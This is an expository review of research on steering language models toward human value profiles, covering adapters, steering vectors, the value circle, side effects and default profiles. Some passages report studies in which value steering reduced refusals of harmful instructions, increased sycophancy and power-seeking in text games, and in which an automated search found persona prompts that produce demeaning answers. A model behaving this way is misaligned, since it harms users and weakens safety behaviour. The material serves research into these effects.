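The researchers suspected that the wording of the training statements was the cause. They checked the statements against two word lists. Words of restraint, such as "follow", "obey" and "rules", appeared in 74.5 percent of the conformity statements, while words of action, such as "choose" and "pursue", appeared in only 20 percent. For values outside the conservation group, about half the statements contained words of action.

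To test this explanation, they had GPT-4o rewrite the conformity statements to describe things a person actively does. They made the opposite change to statements for three successful values, so that a statement about establishing one's own goals became one about goals being important. New adapters trained on the active wording raised the gains for conformity to 3.6 on Falcon3, 2.8 on Llama and 2.0 on Qwen3. The passive wording reduced the gains for the other three values on every model. The gain for universalism on Qwen3 fell from 14.6 to −11.8, so the adapter now moved verdicts in the wrong direction.

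Wording clearly matters, but it doesn't fully explain which values transfer. Judging from the published counts, only about 28 percent of the security and tradition statements together contain action words, yet security transferred better than any other value on Qwen3. The list of restraint words also includes "safe", "secure" and "protect", so it partly detects the topic of security rather than a passive style. The improved gains for conformity are still small, equivalent to one or two percent of verdicts switching to the opposite verdict.

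Training sets should therefore include statements about what a person with the value does. The PVQ consists largely of statements about what someone finds important, so it may be a poor template for training data even though it measures people well.

### Dilemmas and realistic questions under steering

Han and colleagues also tested their value vectors on 2,973 dilemmas, which GPT-4o had written on thirty topics, from family to finance. The researchers had already removed 27 faulty ones. GPT-4o-mini compared the steered and unsteered answers to each dilemma and chose the one that expressed the target value more strongly, or declared a tie. Steering made the answers express the target values more strongly overall, and vectors from prompted answers were slightly more effective than vectors from unprompted ones.

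An answer can win this test without recommending a different decision. In one dilemma, a team leader has to decide whether to ask an employee with problems at home to work extra hours before a deadline. The unsteered model's answer was a private conversation, flexible hours and perhaps a later deadline. The answer from the model steered toward benevolence opened with a plain statement that she should not ask him, followed by much the same suggestions. The second answer is more emphatic, but the employee would be treated similarly under both.

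GPT-4o-mini also sorted the answers that Han and colleagues used to extract the vectors, so the vectors may partly reflect how this particular model classifies expressions of a value. The researchers repeated the comparison with three other judges. The judges agreed only moderately on individual answers (Fleiss' kappa of about 0.44), but the overall trends stayed the same.

The Value Portrait test uses more realistic content, although it is still a rating task. Each of its 284 items pairs a real user's question with a model's response tagged with the values it reflects. The steered model rates, on a six-point scale, how similar the response is to its own thinking. Both kinds of vector raised the scores for the target values. This shows that the effect doesn't depend on the PVQ's descriptions of people, but it doesn't show that the model would have written such a response itself.

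### Actions in text games

In MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventure games, a model reads a scene and picks an action from a numbered list, and that action leads to the next scene. The games award points for achievements, and annotations record how much power the character seeks and how often it violates ethical norms. Playing a game is closer to behavior than judging someone else's conflict, because the model's choices accumulate over the game.

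*From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* tested adapters that lower achievement or power. The prompt told every model to complete achievements and maximize its points, so an adapter for low achievement had to work against an explicit instruction. The table shows the changes relative to the control adapter:

| Value lowered | Measure | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Falcon3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
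| Achievement | Game score | −7.3 | −3.1 | −9.6 |
| Achievement | Violations | −5.0 | −0.5 | −1.4 |
| Power | Game score | +6.6 | −2.2 | −5.2 |
| Power | Power-seeking | 0.0 | +5.5 | −1.7 |
| Power | Violations | −2.1 | +3.3 | −3.3 |

Lowering achievement reduced the game score on all three models, as expected. But a model could also score lower because it plays worse. Lowering power reduced the score on Llama and Falcon3 too, so part of the drop on those models may not be due to lower achievement. The two values had clearly different effects only on Qwen3, where the score fell with less achievement and rose with less power.

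Lowering the models' power value did not reliably make them seek less power in the games. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between the training statements, which describe legitimate authority, wealth and recognition, and the games, which measure power-seeking and harm. A value's name is evidently too broad to predict which actions will change.

Han and colleagues found a more consistent effect when they steered Qwen2.5-7B. The changes are relative to the same model without steering:

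| Steering vector | Power-seeking | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Power, prompted | +11.3% | +12.3% |
| Power, unprompted | +6.6% | +9.0% |
| Benevolence, prompted | −3.1% | −7.5% |
| Benevolence, unprompted | −3.2% | −9.8% |

Power and benevolence moved both measures in opposite directions, so general damage to the model probably doesn't explain the result. But the result comes from one model and only two of the ten values, chosen because they relate obviously to what the games measure. Both papers also changed one value at a time, so they don't show how a model with a complete profile would act. Nor do they show whether the effects would occur in an assistant that uses software tools instead of choosing from a list.

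### The gap between stated values and actions

In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) examined more generally how well language models' actions match their stated values. Their framework, ValueActionLens, contains 14,800 actions informed by values, covering 12 cultures and 11 social topics. They found a substantial mismatch that varied considerably between scenarios and models. They conclude that it is risky to predict a model's behavior from its stated values alone.

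Survey training changed the conformity adapters' ratings without the intended change in their verdicts, so narrowing this gap takes more than changing the statements. How serious the gap is depends on the model's purpose. Bardi and Schwartz found that people's values also predict their actions imperfectly, so a model that simulates people should have a gap about as large as theirs. A developer who wants a model to behave dependably needs the gap to be as small as possible.

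### Long conversations

The most direct evidence on whether a profile lasts comes from Kim and colleagues' 100-turn conversations, in which a benevolence target set by a prompt faded. This result covers only one value, so it doesn't show what happens to the order of values in a whole profile. It also doesn't cover profiles that come from training or steering.

The tests of the other methods provide little evidence on whether a profile's effect lasts, because they mostly score one response at a time. Poole and Jahanbakhsh evaluated single pieces of advice, and Han and colleagues evaluated single answers outside the games. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* leaves dialogue, open-ended advice and long texts to future work. The games involve many successive choices, but the published results are totals, so a strong effect that disappeared by the end would look the same as a weaker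 one that lasted.

Trained and steered profiles may last longer than prompted ones, because an instruction from the first turn becomes a smaller part of the model's input as the conversation grows, while an adapter or a steering vector can act on every new token. But the user's arguments and the model's earlier replies also accumulate, and could pull responses away from the profile whichever method produced it.

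A useful test would ask equivalent questions early and late in a conversation and compare a single prompt, a repeated prompt, an adapter and a vector. It would also measure both how strongly simulated people hold each value and how they rank on it. If one person's benevolence score falls from 8 to 4 and another's from 2 to 1, the first still values benevolence more, but the difference between them has shrunk from 6 points to 3. A rank correlation would not detect the smaller difference, and an average score would not show whether the two people had changed places.

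## What else changes when one value is raised?

If the value circle describes language models as well as people, raising one value should also raise its neighbors and lower its opposites. For example, a model steered toward achievement should also express power values more and benevolence values less. Value anchoring produces this pattern, but perhaps only because the model knows how the people it imitates would answer. Researchers compute a value vector from texts about one value at a time, without having the model imitate anyone, so it is less obvious that steering with the vector should change the other values in the same pattern.

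Whether such side effects are welcome depends on the purpose. Someone who simulates people wants raising achievement to raise power too, because people who value achievement highly usually also value power highly. A developer who wants an assistant to give more weight to security may want every other value to stay the same.

### The circle among value vectors

Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, compared the directions of twenty value vectors with the positions of the values on the circle. The twenty are Schwartz's nineteen values plus objectivity, the pursuit of truth and an unbiased view, which sits between tolerance and independent thought. Twenty equally spaced values are 18 degrees apart, and the expected similarity of two values that are *k* steps apart is the cosine of their angle:

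$$T(k)=\cos(k\times 18^\circ)$$

Stimulation and tradition, for example, are eight steps (144 degrees) apart, so their expected similarity is −0.81. Neighboring values have an expected similarity of 0.95, and exact opposites have −1. Equal spacing is an idealization, and Abootorabi and colleagues note that even human questionnaire data match the circle only approximately.

To get the actual similarities, they subtracted the average of all twenty vectors from each vector and computed the cosine for each of the 190 pairs. The subtraction removes anything the vectors have in common, such as a general difference between value-laden and neutral text. It also makes some vectors point away from others, because the centered vectors add to zero. A negative similarity therefore means that two values are further apart than average, and the original vectors may still point in similar directions.

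The vectors come from a new dataset of 26,428 questions, each with one answer that expresses a value and one that is neutral toward it. Nearly all the questions and value-expressing answers come from the Touché arguments that Kang and colleagues used for value injection, and language models wrote the neutral answers. In a manual check of 100 generated answers, 89 were valid. Each value's vector was built from a sample of 200 questions, with a tenth held back for testing.

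Abootorabi and colleagues tested seven steering methods. Four start from differences in activations between the two kinds of answer. CAA (contrastive activation addition) subtracts the average for one kind from the average for the other, as Han and colleagues did. SAS (sparse activation steering) first uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. SphericalSteer rotates the activations toward the target direction, and ODESteer moves them along a curved path. The other three methods, BiPO, OPT and COLD-Steer, use the model's output to find a vector that makes the value-expressing answer more probable.

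The table shows the rank correlation between expected and actual similarities. The last two columns show how many percentage points more often the steered model chose the answer that expressed the target value.

| Method | Qwen3.5-9B base | Qwen3.5-9B instruction-tuned | Llama 3.1 8B base | Gain, Qwen base | Gain, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering (raw activations) | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.24 | | |
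| SAS | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 10.0 | 19.9 |
| CAA | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 11.7 | 17.6 |
| SphericalSteer | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 9.4 | 17.6 |
| ODESteer | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 9.7 | 6.6 |
| BiPO | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.11 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| OPT | 0.11 | 0.06 | −0.05 | 9.6 | 6.0 |
| COLD-Steer | 0.03 | −0.06 | −0.04 | 5.5 | 7.5 |

All four methods based on activation differences matched the circle better than the raw activations did, while none of the output-based methods had a statistically significant correlation with it. On Qwen, most of the methods raised the target value by similar amounts, so we can infer little about a vector's direction from its success on the target. Abootorabi and colleagues explain that an output-based method accepts any direction that changes the answer, whether or not the model normally uses it to represent the value. On Llama, however, three of the difference-based methods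 raised the target value more than twice as much as any output-based method did, so the comparison there is partly between strong and weak steering.

### How good is the match?

The correlation of 0.51 is clear but moderate, and it leaves most of the variation in similarity unexplained. The reported significance (p < 10⁻¹³) is also overstated, because the test treats the 190 pairs as independent although they come from only twenty vectors. The correlation also depends on the setup. For CAA on Llama 3.1 8B, the paper reports 0.50 in its comparison of methods and 0.37 in its comparison of models.

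The training texts may account for part of the match. A Touché argument can carry several value labels, so neighboring values may get similar vectors only because they share arguments. Mittal and colleagues found the same problem with workplace values. To check for this problem, Abootorabi and colleagues repeated the test with a sample in which about half of the examples had only one label. On Qwen's base model, the correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.31 for SAS and from 0.46 to 0.32 for CAA. The correlation for the raw activations also fell, from 0.22 to 0.12, so the new selection of texts may explain some of the drop. The gap between the two families of methods remained, as it did when they paraphrased all the texts or drew a fresh sample.

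Larger models generally matched Schwartz's circle better. With CAA, the correlation rose from 0.25 for Qwen3.5-0.8B to 0.46 for Qwen3.5-9B, and from 0.13 for the smallest Gemma 3 model tested to 0.41 for the largest. But greater general ability doesn't guarantee a better match, since Gemma 4 31B scored 0.38, below Qwen3.5-4B at 0.41.

The drop after instruction tuning matters more in practice because most people use instruction-tuned models. On Qwen, the correlation was lower in the instruction-tuned model than in the base model with all seven methods. Abootorabi and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning weakens the value structure learned from ordinary text. They made this full comparison on only one model, so the effect may differ in others.

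### From similar vectors to side effects

Similar vectors can have different effects on a model's answers. Abootorabi and colleagues measured cross-value transfer directly by steering toward each of twenty values in turn and testing the model on the questions for the other nineteen. Each question offered one answer that expressed the tested value and one neutral answer. The transfer score is the change in how often the model chose the answer that expressed the value, which gives 380 scores, one for each ordered pair of values.

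Some vectors raise almost every value, and some values rise whichever vector is used. To correct for both tendencies, the researchers subtracted the average effect of each vector and the average change in each tested value. They then multiplied each corrected score, $T_{\text{res}}$, by the expected similarity of the pair and averaged the products:

$$\text{Transfer fidelity}=\frac{1}{380}\sum_{A\ne B}T_{\text{res}}[A,B]\,\cos(k_{AB}\times 18^\circ)$$

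where *k<sub>AB</sub>* is the number of steps between the two values. The result is high if steering raises nearby values and lowers distant ones, relative to the averages.

Because of the correction, a value can count as "lower" even when the model chooses answers that express it more often than before. Suppose steering toward achievement raises power by 8 points, benevolence by 4 and the average value by 6. If no correction for the tested values is needed, subtracting the average gives power +2 and benevolence −2, so benevolence counts as suppressed. The measure can show whether side effects are ordered like the circle, but not whether steering toward a value reduces its opposites.

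The difference-based methods had much higher transfer fidelity than the output-based ones on both base models. The researchers also averaged the transfer scores at each distance from one to ten steps and measured how consistently the averages fell with distance, where a score of 1 means a perfectly consistent decline. The difference-based methods scored between 0.33 and 0.83 on Qwen and between 0.43 and 0.99 on Llama. The output-based methods scored at most 0.20 on Qwen and below zero on Llama, where their transfer scores tended to rise with distance.

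Abootorabi and colleagues conclude that a vector's match with the circle predicts orderly side effects better than its success on the target does. The evidence is thin. Seven methods on two models give only 14 data points, and the advantage in correlation was 0.06 on one measure of transfer and 0.18 on the other. Shared labels may also inflate transfer. If an answer in the power test also expresses achievement, steering a model toward achievement could make it choose that answer even if its preference for power hasn't changed. Each value has about 20 test questions, a tenth of its 200, so one changed answer moves a score by 5 points.

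Judging by these results, vectors built from activation differences are the better choice for setting a realistic profile. Simply subtracting averages worked nearly as well as, or better than, the more elaborate methods.

### Side effects that run in one direction

Schwartz's circle is symmetrical, so changing tradition should affect conformity as much as changing conformity affects tradition. In practice, the two effects may be unequal. A causal graph can represent this because it has an arrow from one value to another only if changing the first changes the second.

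*Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* (2025) applies causal graphs to values in language models because steering some values, with prompts or a sparse autoencoder, also changes others. According to Abootorabi and colleagues, the paper infers the graphs from questionnaire answers given in different roles and from changes to sparse-autoencoder features. The models' graphs differed from the human reference graphs but were useful for choosing interventions with fewer side effects.

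Suppose a model's graph has an arrow from tradition to conformity but none back. Steering tradition would then change both values, so a developer who wants more conformity without changing tradition should steer conformity directly. A developer who relied on the human graph could choose the wrong intervention if its arrows differ from the model's. For simulating people, however, an intervention with few side effects may be a poor choice, because a profile in which only one value has changed may not resemble any real person's.

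### The value alignment tax

Raising one value can change another without changing its average. For example, a prompt might raise benevolence in half of the situations and lower it by the same amount in the other half. In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) therefore measured whether the changes in different values rise and fall together across situations.

The dataset has 264 everyday scenes, two for each combination of 12 countries and 11 topics. For each scene, a language model wrote one action that expresses and one that suppresses each of 56 narrow values, which belong to Schwartz's ten basic values, for a total of 29,568 actions. The model under test rates the actions on a five-point scale before and after an intervention, and the ratings become value scores between −1 and 1.

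Chen and Shen define the gain as the change in the target value's average score. For the other values, they first calculate the average change per unit of gain. If security rises by 0.20 and conformity by 0.05, conformity has moved by a quarter as much as the target. The tax itself is based on correlations. For every pair of basic values, they correlate the changes across samples and put the results in a table *R*. The tax for the whole system is

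$$\text{nVAT}=\frac{\lVert R\rVert_F}{\sqrt{10}}$$

where ‖*R*‖<sub>F</sub> is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. A high tax means that values change together, for better or worse.

The researchers used prompts with two, four or eight example decisions to reinforce security or suppress power, hedonism or stimulation in DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-4B. Gains ranged from −0.18 to 0.83, but the tax stayed between 0.09 and 0.15. Similar gains sometimes came with different taxes. For example, suppressing power produced a gain of 0.11 and a tax of 0.09 on DeepSeek, compared with a gain of 0.12 and a tax of 0.14 on GPT-4o-mini.

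These taxes appear to be small. The formula as written includes each value's correlation with itself, which is always 1, so it could never give a tax below 1. The reported taxes are below 1, so they must leave out these self-correlations. If so, a tax of 0.12 corresponds to a typical correlation of only 0.04 between the changes in two different values. Many differences between prompts on the same model are no larger than the reported standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.02.

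Chen and Shen argue that the tax recovers the value circle because values with high taxes lie close together. Conformity, tradition and security, which often had high taxes, are neighbors on the circle. But this is a weaker result than orderly transfer, since the circle implies that raising different values should affect different neighbors. Some of the strongest links also joined values that are far apart.

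They also trained Qwen3-4B to suppress power. They report that supervised fine-tuning raised the tax only modestly, whereas DPO reached comparable or higher gains with a much higher tax. In the published checkpoints, however, fine-tuning never gained more than 0.029, and at four of the six checkpoints the target moved the wrong way. DPO reached a gain of 0.125 with a tax of 0.131. Because fine-tuning hardly changed the target, the comparison can't show which method has fewer side effects at equal strength.

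### Changes in safety and manner

Raising a value can also affect how a model handles dangerous requests and how it presents itself. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* tested this with fifteen everyday values, such as empathy, honesty and creativity. They are not Schwartz's values, so the results are indirect evidence about a Schwartz profile.

The researchers took pairs of answers from four existing preference datasets and had a language model list the values in each answer. For each target value, they kept the pairs in which only one answer expressed it and made that answer the preferred one. They then trained LoRA adapters with DPO on eight models of 8 to 13 billion parameters. Some were base models and others had already had chat training. The table shows how often four of the models expressed the target value in answers to 6,360 prompts about political topics, in percent:

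| Model | Original | Prompt | DPO | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 1.4 | 1.2 | 8.8 | 27.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 2.8 | 16.2 | 4.3 | 21.5 |
| OLMo 2 13B Instruct | 2.7 | 53.8 | 3.9 | 56.4 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B Instruct | 2.8 | 42.9 | 4.5 | 48.8 |

Raising one value also raised related ones. Models trained and prompted for justice often expressed fairness, and those trained for creativity expressed innovation. Attempts to raise a value could also fail completely. When the target was deception, chat-trained models most often expressed transparency and accountability.

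To test safety, the researchers gave the models 500 harmful instructions and counted refusals. Compared with the original models, refusals rose for empathy, honesty, legality and privacy, and fell for violence and deception. Creativity reduced refusals more than any other value, including violence. The paper warns that even positive or neutral values can make a model less safe, but creativity, which it classes as neutral, was the only value outside the negative ones that reduced refusals. The test contained only harmful requests, so it can't show whether the more cautious models also refused harmless ones.

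A separate test measured fourteen kinds of human-like behavior, such as claiming emotions or a personal history. Raising any of the fifteen values increased expressions of empathy and validation of the user's feelings and opinions, but reduced expressions of desire. Mistral Nemo trained for open-mindedness showed the most empathy and emotion, and the version trained for humor made more claims to have a physical body. The researchers are concerned that more validation could make models sycophantic, or too ready to agree with users.

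Scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed. Poole and Jahanbakhsh, by contrast, found that the logical quality of advice fell, but a multiple-choice test doesn't measure how well a model weighs a dilemma.

### The value or the training?

Refusals rose with some values and fell with others although the training procedure was the same, so the content of the data and prompts must matter. Empathy and validation, however, increased with all fifteen values, including violence and deception, which suggests a common cause. One possible cause is the preference data, in which empathy was by far the most frequent of the fifteen values. Any training on these conversations might make a model sound warmer.

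The experiment compares each changed model only with its original, so it can't fully separate these causes. A useful control would be a model trained on the same number of randomly chosen pairs. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* had a similar control, an adapter trained on unchanged survey ratings, but did not use it to test refusals. The results for refusals and human-like behavior also combine the effects of DPO and a prompt, and on the instruction-tuned models the prompt caused most of the change.

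Even the content effect may not come from the value alone. Two of the four datasets deal largely with harmful requests. In pairs chosen for legality, the preferred answer may often be the one that warns that something is illegal, so training on these pairs would also teach the model to refuse. Yao and colleagues' question about hitmen had the same problem.

The side effects of raising a value can also depend on the training data. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* describes a result from Ibrahim and colleagues, who trained models on answers that GPT-4 had rewritten to be warmer and more empathetic. Those models became more sycophantic and made more factual errors, whereas training for empathy on existing preference data left knowledge scores almost unchanged.

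In *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs* (2025), Choi, Lee and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to induce Schwartz values such as benevolence and achievement, then analyzed the safety of the resulting answers. Chen and Shen cite the paper as evidence that fine-tuning on values can amplify harmful behavior. To attribute such harm to a particular value, a study has to compare models trained on different values with one another and with a model trained similarly but without a value target.

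### Harmful personas without any training

Harm can also arise when the weights don't change. In *When Personas Become Harmful*, Shen, Logeswaran and colleagues (2026) studied prompts that combine a persona with a controversial topic. Neither part has to be malicious. For example, a model playing someone who opposes same-sex marriage because of traditional religious convictions may go beyond that position and demean gay people.

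The topics came from a debate website and from international and local news. GPT-4.1 matched each topic with a Schwartz value and wrote two opposed personas, using items from the 40-item PVQ as examples. These first personas usually did not produce harmful answers. An automated process then revised the topics and personas over several rounds, using scores of GPT-4o-mini's answers as a guide. It found a harmful answer for 47 percent of the debate topics and 55 percent of the news topics. These figures measure how often a deliberate search succeeds, so they are weak evidence of how often ordinary value prompts cause harm.

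Shen and colleagues also gave the resulting personas to five open models. The table shows average harm scores from 0 to 1, as rated by a language model:

| Model | No persona | Persona | Persona, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.113 | 0.619 | 0.369 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.078 | 0.647 | 0.394 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.051 | 0.574 | 0.251 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.035 | 0.420 | 0.268 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.026 | 0.616 | 0.245 |

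The persona alone made the difference between the first two columns, so harm can occur without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can even reduce harm, as the last column shows. A language model rewrote the harmful answers to respect others while keeping the persona's position, and the models were then fine-tuned on the rewrites. Their answers stayed fairly faithful to the personas, scoring 0.64 to 0.77, compared with 0.64 to 0.84 before.

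Other judges mostly confirmed the automatic scorer's harmful labels. Four models from different developers rated between 70 and 92 percent of a sample of 1,472 answers with that label as harmful. Three people who checked 60 answers of all kinds agreed with 93 percent of the harmful labels. They also found harm in 24 percent of the persona answers that the scorer had labeled safe, so it probably missed some cases.

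Personas built on power and tradition produced harm most reliably, while those built on universalism, stimulation and self-direction did so less reliably. Some values may be riskier to raise than others, but the definition of harm may also favor some values. Shen and colleagues based it on UNESCO's principles of global citizenship, which include respect for diversity and equality and so overlap with universalism. They acknowledge the objection that these principles carry liberal democratic values. An answer that puts tradition above tolerance is therefore more likely to count as harmful than one that does the opposite. Scoring the same answers under a narrower definition, such as threats or incitement to violence, would show how much of the difference remains.

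## Do models have a default profile that resists steering?

Most language models express a similar value profile when nobody asks for a particular one. Ye and colleagues conclude from published tests of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Gemini Pro and the Gemma and Llama series that models lean toward universalism, benevolence, conformity and security, and away from power and achievement. Advanced models also make mostly prosocial choices in tests of how they divide resources between themselves and others, which is consistent with this profile.

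The default still varies between models and between versions of the same model. Ye and colleagues report that Llama 2 and Phi tend toward Western liberal values, but list Llama 3 and Yi as exceptions. They also warn that models often give socially desirable answers on personality tests, which inflates their scores. Value questionnaires could have the same problem, because caring about others sounds better than wanting power.

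Advice is a useful check because the model doesn't have to describe itself. Poole and Jahanbakhsh gave their base model no information about the user, so the rank correlation between its advice and a user's profile shows how closely the model's default resembles that person's priorities. On Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.24 for users who put the protection of nature first and −0.04 for those who put dominance first. The correlation for the dominance group was also negative on Qwen3-8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. These results support a default profile of high universalism and low power. Security fits less well, since the correlation for users who put personal security first was at most 0.04 on all three models.

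### The same questions in 625 settings

A model's default profile should stay fairly stable across prompts. *Do LLMs Have Values?* describes a test of 106 models with 242 questions from the World Values Survey, each placed in 625 prompt backgrounds. The backgrounds combine five levels each of economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and position in a hierarchy. This gives about 151,000 question-and-background pairs per model. The researchers converted the answers into scores from 0 to 1 for the ten basic values.

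They then modeled how far a value moves as a background becomes more extreme:

$$|\Delta v|\approx|\chi|\,p-\gamma p^2$$

Here *p* is the strength of the pressure from 0 to 1, χ is the value's initial sensitivity to it, and γ describes how quickly the effect levels off. If χ is 0.4 and γ is 0.3 (both invented numbers), the value shifts by 0.08 at a pressure of 0.25, 0.125 at 0.5 and 0.10 at 1, so the extreme background has less effect than the moderate one.

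Power, stimulation and hedonism changed most across the backgrounds, while universalism and benevolence hardly changed. Social norms significantly affected eight of the ten values, and hierarchy affected six. Asking the models to reason step by step made them about 12 percent less sensitive to the backgrounds overall but 13 percent more sensitive to risk.

If these results are right, the values at the top of the default profile are more stable than those at the bottom. Models keep ranking care for others high in very different settings, but their low ranking of power depends on the situation. Power may still be hard to control, because a background can shift a value without shifting it to where a developer wants it.

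### Problems with the measurement

The World Values Survey was not designed to measure Schwartz's values, so the researchers had five language models decide which values each question reflects. All five assigned a question about the importance of friends to stimulation and conformity, although in Schwartz's theory concern for people one is close to belongs to benevolence. Agreement among the models therefore doesn't guarantee a sensible label.

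The human results also look odd. The paper lists power as the second most important value for the average respondent worldwide, whereas power had the lowest average in the European data that GESIS documents. The scores for power and stimulation may also depend on very few questions. In the paper's tests of interventions, every shift in power is close to a multiple of one sixth, and every shift in stimulation is a multiple of one eighth. Two questions per value would produce this pattern. One changed answer would then move the score a lot, which could partly explain why these two values seem so sensitive to context.

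The paper sorts the survey's respondents into five types and finds that nine of twelve closed models most resemble a type with high stimulation, power and self-direction, which makes up 10.5 percent of people. It describes models as close to a minority with an extreme orientation toward power. But power is not among the top three values of any of the twelve models. Stimulation is the top value for all nine matched models, which could account for the match. The result doesn't overturn the usual finding that models score low on power, but it shows how much a default profile depends on the questions and scoring.

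The researchers also claim that models have a rigid core of values that resists correction. Part of their evidence is that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 often repeated the same wrong answer when predicting emojis for tweets, but such errors have little to do with value priorities. The stability of universalism and benevolence across the 625 backgrounds is more relevant, though the doubts about measurement apply to it.

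### Can the right intervention be predicted?

The researchers used these measurements to recommend the cheapest method expected to move each value. They tested the recommendations for all ten values on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5-7B, using a separate safety dataset:

| Recommended method | Cases | Confirmed by the test |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 12 | 12 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 2 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning or DPO | 5 | 1 |
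| Further pretraining | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 14 |

The framework was right in 70 percent of cases. Recommending a prompt every time would have been right in 85 percent, because a prompt was enough in 17 of the 20 cases. The framework predicted that power would need training on both models, but a prompt was enough on both. Prompts did not move tradition far enough on either model, or security on Llama.

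The threshold for "far enough" is modest. The researchers based it on typical differences between countries, and the published results imply that it is about 0.2 on the scale from 0 to 1. They counted the size of a shift regardless of its direction, so the test measures whether a method can move a value, which is easier than moving it to a target.

In one of the paper's tests with specific targets, a prompt raised Qwen2.5-7B's power score from 0.44 to the target of 0.85, while the other nine values stayed close to their original scores. This contradicts the paper's recommendation that changing power on this model needs training. It also suggests that a prompt can change one value without the changes in other values that the value circle predicts. That suits a developer who wants to adjust a single value, but not someone simulating a person.

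### Which users get the worst match?

Poole and Jahanbakhsh report results separately by users' top value. The table averages the published rank correlations on Llama 3.1 8B within each higher-order group. It omits hedonism, face and humility, which lie on the borders between groups.

| User's top value belongs to | Base model | Selected values in the prompt | LoRA-DPO + selected values | Total gain |
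|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Conservation | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Openness to change | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Self-enhancement | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.43 |

On average, users who put self-enhancement first got the advice that matched their priorities least with every method, including those not shown here. Even the best method did only about as well for them as a prompt alone did for users who put self-transcendence first.

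Poole and Jahanbakhsh call self-enhancement the hardest group to steer and conjecture that its values conflict with the model's prosocial, cautious defaults. But the group that ended lowest also gained the most, as the last column of the table shows, which complicates this reading. Users who put dominance first went from −0.04 to 0.41, a gain of 0.45, while those who put nature first went from 0.24 to 0.61, a gain of 0.37. The largest gain, 0.52, was for users who put control of resources first, and the smallest, 0.31, was for those who put concern for all people first.

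The other models show a similar pattern. On Qwen3-8B, the combined method raised the average for self-enhancement by 0.52 and for self-transcendence by 0.48. On Gemini, the selective prompt raised both by just under 0.3. Achievement is the exception within the self-enhancement group. It had the smallest gain of any value on both models, so if any value resisted steering in these experiments, it was achievement rather than power.

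### Harder to steer, or further to go?

Different starting points explain much of the remaining gap. The default already resembled some users' priorities and slightly reversed others', so similar improvements still produced a closer match for some users than for others. Adjustable steering strengths could compensate for this, but Poole and Jahanbakhsh leave them to later systems.

Equal gains don't prove equal difficulty, because a correlation can't exceed 1 and users who start high have less room to improve. The nature group achieved 49 percent of its possible gain of 0.76, and the dominance group achieved 43 percent of its possible gain of 1.04, so by this measure dominance was slightly harder to steer. The real ceiling is unknown but probably below 1, because the system targets only two values and the LLM judge is imprecise. We therefore can't say exactly how much room each group had.

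Developers train chat models to be considerate and cautious, which may also make them resist instructions to express other values. When the prompt contained the full profile, users who put dominance first gained only 0.08 on Llama, half the average gain of 0.16. But they gained 0.27 with the selective prompt, slightly more than the average of 0.24. A model may therefore revert to its default profile mainly when the prompt doesn't single out the relevant priorities. Even with the full profile, the weak result didn't extend to all users who prioritized power, since those who put resources first gained 0.21.

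Kim and colleagues found stronger evidence of resistance. Phi-4 hardly responded to their prompts to reject universalism or benevolence. The values that stayed stable in the 625-background test belong to the same part of Schwartz's circle. Models may therefore be harder to steer away from care for others than toward expressing ambition.

Comparing a model before and after chat training would test this more directly. If training created the resistance, the same intervention should raise self-enhancement more easily in the earlier version. Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested only chat-trained models. Abootorabi and colleagues compared the two stages of one model and found weaker value geometry (a less orderly arrangement of values) after instruction tuning, but this is not a measure of resistance to steering.

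The judges could also contribute to the gap. The judge that rates logic may give self-interested advice lower scores, but those scores aren't used to calculate the rank correlation, so they can't explain why prompts matched these users poorly.

The judge that rates values is a more likely source of error in the correlations. If it treated polite wording as benevolence, it would give advice a high benevolence score even when the recommendation put ambition first. This would weaken the match for users who rank benevolence low. Human readers agreed with this judge only moderately, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh don't report the agreement for each value. To test for this error, people would need to rate advice written for users who put power first, including advice from the trained models.

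The comparison also covers only eight users per top value, all with deliberately unusual profiles. It groups users by their top value, which is often not one of the two values the system targets for a given request. The results therefore show how well the system served each group of users, and only indirectly how hard each value is to steer.

### A mixture of perspectives or a trained character?

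In *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023) describe a model as a collection of perspectives with different values, rather than as having one set of values. The context determines which perspective the model expresses. They found that even text unrelated to values, such as computer code, could change a model's questionnaire answers. On this view, a default profile is the set of values a model expresses in one common context, and a value prompt selects a different perspective.

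Value anchoring fits this account well because it produces very different profiles from the same model. The review by Ye and colleagues also lists models from several developers, including the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, whose values changed with the profile in the prompt. These changes challenge the assumption, taken from human psychology, that values are stable.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* accepts that answers vary with context, but argues that they vary around a center set by training. It represents each model as a distribution of answers, because a single score would hide this variation. In its maps, successive generations from GPT-2 to GPT-5 form tighter clusters, and instruction tuning moves the center. The direction of this move differs between model families, so training a model to be helpful doesn't always produce the same profile.

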